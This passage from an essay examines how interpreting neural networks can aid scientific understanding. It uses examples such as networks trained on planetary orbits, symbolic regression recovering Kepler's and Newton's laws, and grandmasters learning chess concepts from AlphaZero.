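The network with 100 positions also predicted distant positions more accurately, because errors matter less when many positions determine the ellipse. Choosing between the two networks by accuracy alone would have meant choosing the one that used Kepler's method.

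These figures also make the correlation of 0.91 less impressive. It corresponds to explaining about 83% of the variation in force, and even the network that relies on ellipses reached about 90%. The comparison is rough because the networks and tests differ, but a result at this level can't show which method a network uses.

### The model or the world

The orbit experiment had become a standard example of the gap between prediction and explanation before these replies circulated widely. Posner and colleagues call it the starkest example. They conclude that interpretability research is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". In their view, the main obstacle is that networks often contain no genuine mechanism to read, as the single-cell models also suggest, rather than that networks are hard to read. They therefore think researchers have to encourage explanatory structure during training.

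The claim about the obstacle is too strong in the case of orbits. The network given two positions represented force almost perfectly, so someone who read it would have found a real physical quantity. But it did so only after researchers had restricted it, which is roughly the remedy that Posner and colleagues propose.

Someone who read the network that saw 100 positions would learn, as Kepler did, that planets move in ellipses. That is a fact about the world as well as about the model, but it doesn't explain why planets move that way. Posner and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a classic example from the philosophy of science. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height, or the height from the shadow. Both calculations are correct, and a network trained to predict can use either, but only the height explains the shadow.

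So can a protein model. Even with a complete circuit for latent 4,071, the biologist wouldn't know why the protein has a zinc finger. Reading a network shows which regularity it relies on, but deciding whether that regularity is a mechanism takes evidence from outside the network.

Liu and colleagues point out the further difficulty that they had to know what to look for. They tested for forces and ellipses because physicists have known about both for centuries. Without Newton, researchers would have seen a direction in the activations that improved the predictions but matched no named quantity. They could still have treated it as a candidate quantity and checked whether it helped predict something else, such as the tides.

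Known physics is therefore a good place to practise. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald apply a sparse autoencoder to Walrus, a model of fluids and other continuous materials, and ask whether the model's internal behaviour agrees with the physics it reproduces.

### Does opacity matter?

Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that weak evidence linking a network to a phenomenon, which Sullivan calls link uncertainty, is the main obstacle to understanding the phenomenon with the network, and that opacity matters much less. Doctors already have good evidence that the look of a skin lesion is related to cancer, so a network that classifies lesions can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations. Sullivan contrasts this with a network that supposedly detects sexual orientation from photographs of faces, where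 the main problem is the lack of evidence that faces reveal sexual orientation.

In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that whether scientists must understand the network depends on what it means to understand the phenomenon. If understanding means something modest, such as knowing that the look of a lesion carries information about cancer, they accept Sullivan's claim but find it rather weak. If it means being able to explain the phenomenon, they think scientists do have to understand the network.

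The orbit networks support Räz and Beisbart's view of explanation. The evidence linking those networks to gravity could hardly be better, because the training data came from Newton's laws and the predictions were nearly perfect. Yet nobody could tell without looking inside a network whether it relied on forces or ellipses. To use a network to explain the orbits, researchers need evidence linking its *parts* to nature, and they can't collect that evidence until they identify the parts.

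Sullivan is right, though, that understanding a model doesn't replace empirical evidence, which interpretability researchers can easily forget. Even if the biologist understood every connection of latent 4,071, showing that the protein binds zinc would still require laboratory work.

Eamon Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* defends opaque networks in a different way, by separating how scientists come across an idea from how they justify it. Duede argues that a network's opacity does no harm if the justification doesn't rely on the network. His example is a 2021 result about mathematical knots. Mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of a knot from its geometric properties. The network predicted it surprisingly well, and by checking which inputs affected its answers most, they found that only a few mattered. They used these to form a conjecture,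 found that it was false, and proved a corrected version. Readers can check the proof without knowing that the network existed.

Similarly, in geology, DeVries and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow large earthquakes, and found that its predictions closely tracked some simple measures of stress in the rock. A year later, Mignan and Broccardo showed that a formula with two adjustable numbers predicted the aftershocks equally well. The network had helped researchers find something useful, but they no longer needed it to make these predictions.

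This defence covers only what someone can check independently. Laboratories will never check most of AlphaFold's predicted structures by experiment, so biologists use the predictions as evidence and trust them because of AlphaFold's track record. Duede accepts that opacity is a problem when scientists use predictions this way.

The distinction between discovery and justification also leaves out the time that checking takes. A mathematician can test a conjecture about knots on a computer in minutes, but a biologist's experiments take much longer, so the biologist will want to know what each suggestion is based on before choosing which to test.

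### Turning a network into a formula

The two-number formula for aftershocks suggests a way to avoid reading a network at all. Researchers can treat it as a source of clean data and look for a short formula that gives the same answers. The search is called symbolic regression, and it is older than deep learning. King traces it to BACON, a program from the 1970s and 1980s that looked for combinations of measurements that stay constant. If two quantities rise together, it tries dividing one by the other, and if one rises while the other falls, it tries multiplying them. The method works well on the planets, with the distance D from the Sun measured in Earth's distances and the orbital period P in years:

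| Quantity | Earth | Mars | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1.524 | 5.203 |
| P | 1 | 1.881 | 11.86 |
| D/P | 1 | 0.810 | 0.439 |
| D²/P | 1 | 1.235 | 2.283 |
| D³/P² | 1 | 1.000 | 1.001 |

A planet's distance from the Sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the first step is to take the ratio D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the next step is to multiply it by D, which gives D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the last step is to multiply those two. Their product, D³/P², is practically the same for all three planets, which is Kepler's third law.

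Pablo Lemos and colleagues went on to Newton's law in *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning*, using a neural network as an intermediate step:

1. They assumed that each body's acceleration is the sum of the forces from all the other bodies, divided by its own mass. A network computes the force between any two bodies, and the masses are unknown numbers that training has to find.
2. They trained this model on about 30 years of data on the Sun, the planets and the large moons, until the calculated accelerations matched the real ones.
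3. They recorded the forces that the network computed for many pairs of bodies and searched for formulas that fit, preferring short ones. Suppose the network gives 1.00, 0.26 and 0.06 at distances 1, 2 and 4. The formula 1/r is wrong by up to 0.24, while 1/r² is never wrong by more than 0.01. A longer formula could match all three numbers exactly, but the gain would be too small to justify the extra symbols.
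4. The search returned Newton's law, with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r².

The estimated masses were also accurate, up to a common factor. Orbits alone can't determine that factor, because doubling every mass and halving G would leave all the motions unchanged.

The first step supplies much of the physics, including Newton's second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass. Lemos and colleagues also built in the third law, that two bodies pull on each other equally hard, and the assumption that the laws are the same in every place and direction. They still had to discover how the force depends on mass and distance. This is the core of the law of gravitation, but the built-in physics had already narrowed the problem to finding it. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained had none of this physics built in.

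Symbolic regression returns a formula whether or not there is a law to find. The search by Vafa and colleagues allowed sines, cosines and up to 20 symbols, so when the network's answers followed no simple rule, the search built a formula out of sines and cosines. An absurd formula is easy to spot, but a plausible one can be just as wrong if the data cover a narrow range. Between distances of 1 and 1.1, for example, a straight line matches 1/r² to within 0.7%. At distance 2, the same line gives a force of −0.74 instead of 0.25, so the Sun would push the planet away. Earth's distance from the Sun varies by only about 3% over a year, so telling the two formulas apart from Earth's orbit alone would require very precise measurements.

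The search also needs the right quantities to start from. BACON received distances and periods, and Lemos and colleagues supplied distances and a parameter for each mass. King describes inventing new concepts, rather than combining given ones, as an unsolved challenge. A biologist who fed amino acid letters into such a search would need it to find both the concepts and the formula. There may also be no short formula to find, since much of what a protein model learns results from evolutionary accidents.

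Computation is a further limit. The physicist Miles Cranmer, who worked on the orbit study with Lemos, says in Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI* (2025) that the resulting equations are easy to interpret and tend to hold up better outside the original data, but that finding them takes an enormous amount of computation. If each additional symbol multiplies the number of candidate equations by five, there are about 95 trillion with 20 symbols. Practical programs test only a tiny fraction of them and can miss the best one.

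For these reasons, the method suits a small part of a network better than the whole. Lemos and colleagues looked for a formula that describes a single pair of bodies rather than the entire solar system. They could do this because they had designed one part of the network to do the computation for a single pair.

### Building the structure in

That design follows a more general strategy of giving a model interpretable parts from the start instead of searching for them afterwards. The statistician Bryon Aragam argues in Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* that this is possible even for the largest and deepest networks. In Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (November 2026), Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl set out a programme with separate steps for constraining, building and interpreting scientific models.

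Keeping interpretation as a separate step seems right. In a model of a nerve cell with one number for each kind of channel that carries current through the cell's membrane, every number has a meaning before training begins. But if two kinds of channel have nearly the same effect on the cell, measurements of its voltage fix only the sum of their two numbers, and training could divide that sum between them in any proportion. A biologist would know what each number is supposed to mean but not whether its value is right.

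Posner and colleagues propose a broader version, which they call Mechanistic World Models. Its unit is a mechanism

m = (V, f)

where V is a set of things with their properties and f is a rule for how they change. For gravity, V would be two bodies with masses and positions, and f would be the force between them and its effect on their motion. The model would keep a library of such mechanisms and combine them to explain new observations, so that the same rule could serve for planets, moons and comets. This is a blueprint for future systems. Its main attraction for science is that a mechanism that works in many settings is more likely to correspond to something real than one that works in a single setting.

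Building structure into a network usually makes it less accurate or increases the computation it needs. The orbit network given two positions learned Newton's force but predicted distant positions less accurately than the one given 100. The language models with mostly zero weights needed far more computation than equally capable ordinary ones. The assumptions also have to be right. If Lemos and colleagues had assumed a force that acts only between neighbouring planets, no amount of data would have led them to Newton's law.

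The best assumptions are probably weak ones. Limiting the network to two positions requires assuming only that the future depends on the recent past, which is true of many physical systems, not anything about gravity. A biologist could try a comparable restriction for proteins, such as letting amino acids affect one another directly only if they are close together in the folded structure. The biologist would still have to test whether the model's parts match real mechanisms, because a part labelled "contact" can also come to store other information during training.

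### Teaching people what a network has learned

All these methods try to put the network's knowledge into terms that people already understand. Another approach is to teach people new concepts from the network. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned entirely by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separate its preferred line of play from a worse alternative. The paper treated each direction as a possible concept and kept only those that another network could learn from examples and that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of games between people. It then turned positions in which a concept was strongly present into puzzles.

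Four grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, Kim took the approach from educational research. Learners make the most progress on tasks slightly too hard to do alone but possible with help, a range known as the zone of proximal development.

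All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first ones. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, because anyone who has just studied a set of AlphaZero's moves may look for unusual moves in the next set, whatever the concept. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves for *unrelated* concepts would help to separate the effect of practice from that of learning the concept.

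The scores also don't show what the grandmasters learned. Their comments suggested that they consciously understood some of the ideas, but Newsroom America reports that it is hard to judge how completely. A player can pick the right move by feel without being able to explain why it is right. And better puzzle scores don't show that the players would win more games.

For chess players that may not matter, but scientists have to be able to explain their methods to colleagues. Science also has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. The nearest thing for the biologist might be a version of the clicking test that Colin and colleagues used for images. The biologist would study proteins on which an unlabelled latent is active, predict where it is active on new ones, and be corrected immediately. After a few hundred proteins, the biologist might recognise a pattern that no database describes and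 find words for it later. This would teach the biologist what the model detects, but an experiment would still have to show what the pattern does in a cell.

The time this training takes limits how much anyone can learn from it. If learning one latent took an hour, learning a dictionary of 16,384 would take eight years of full-time work. People would have to choose which concepts are worth learning, and to do so they would first need some idea of what the concepts are.

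### Solutions that nobody understands

Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will probably soon find solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because Krenn thinks the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

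How bad this would be depends on what people want from the solution. An engineer who needs a better solar cell can build it and measure its output, but a physicist who wants to know why it works would have learned little except that such a cell is possible. Even that is useful, because the physicist then knows that an explanation exists and has a working example to study.

Krenn argues that tools, possibly based on AI, could still break such solutions into parts that people can manage. There is some precedent. AI helped to shorten the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis drastically within days of its release. Interpretability researchers have also broken down some of a language model's computations, such as its method for adding two numbers.

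Breaking a solution into small parts is not enough to make it understandable, however. The shortened proof is still very long, and a language model's neurons are hard to follow together even if each has a simple description. Physicists deal with this problem by replacing many parts with one new concept, as they did when they described a gas by its temperature instead of its molecules. To do what Krenn hopes, a tool would also have to find a concept like this, and someone would then have to check that it leaves out nothing that matters.

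AI systems may turn out to be good at finding concepts and teaching them, and a physicist could test this on solved problems. The physicist could train a system on text with every mention of temperature removed, give it a detailed simulation of a gas, and see whether it arrives at the concept and can teach it to a student who has never heard of it. If the student could then predict what happens when two gases mix, without running the simulation, the system would have passed on some understanding along with the answer.
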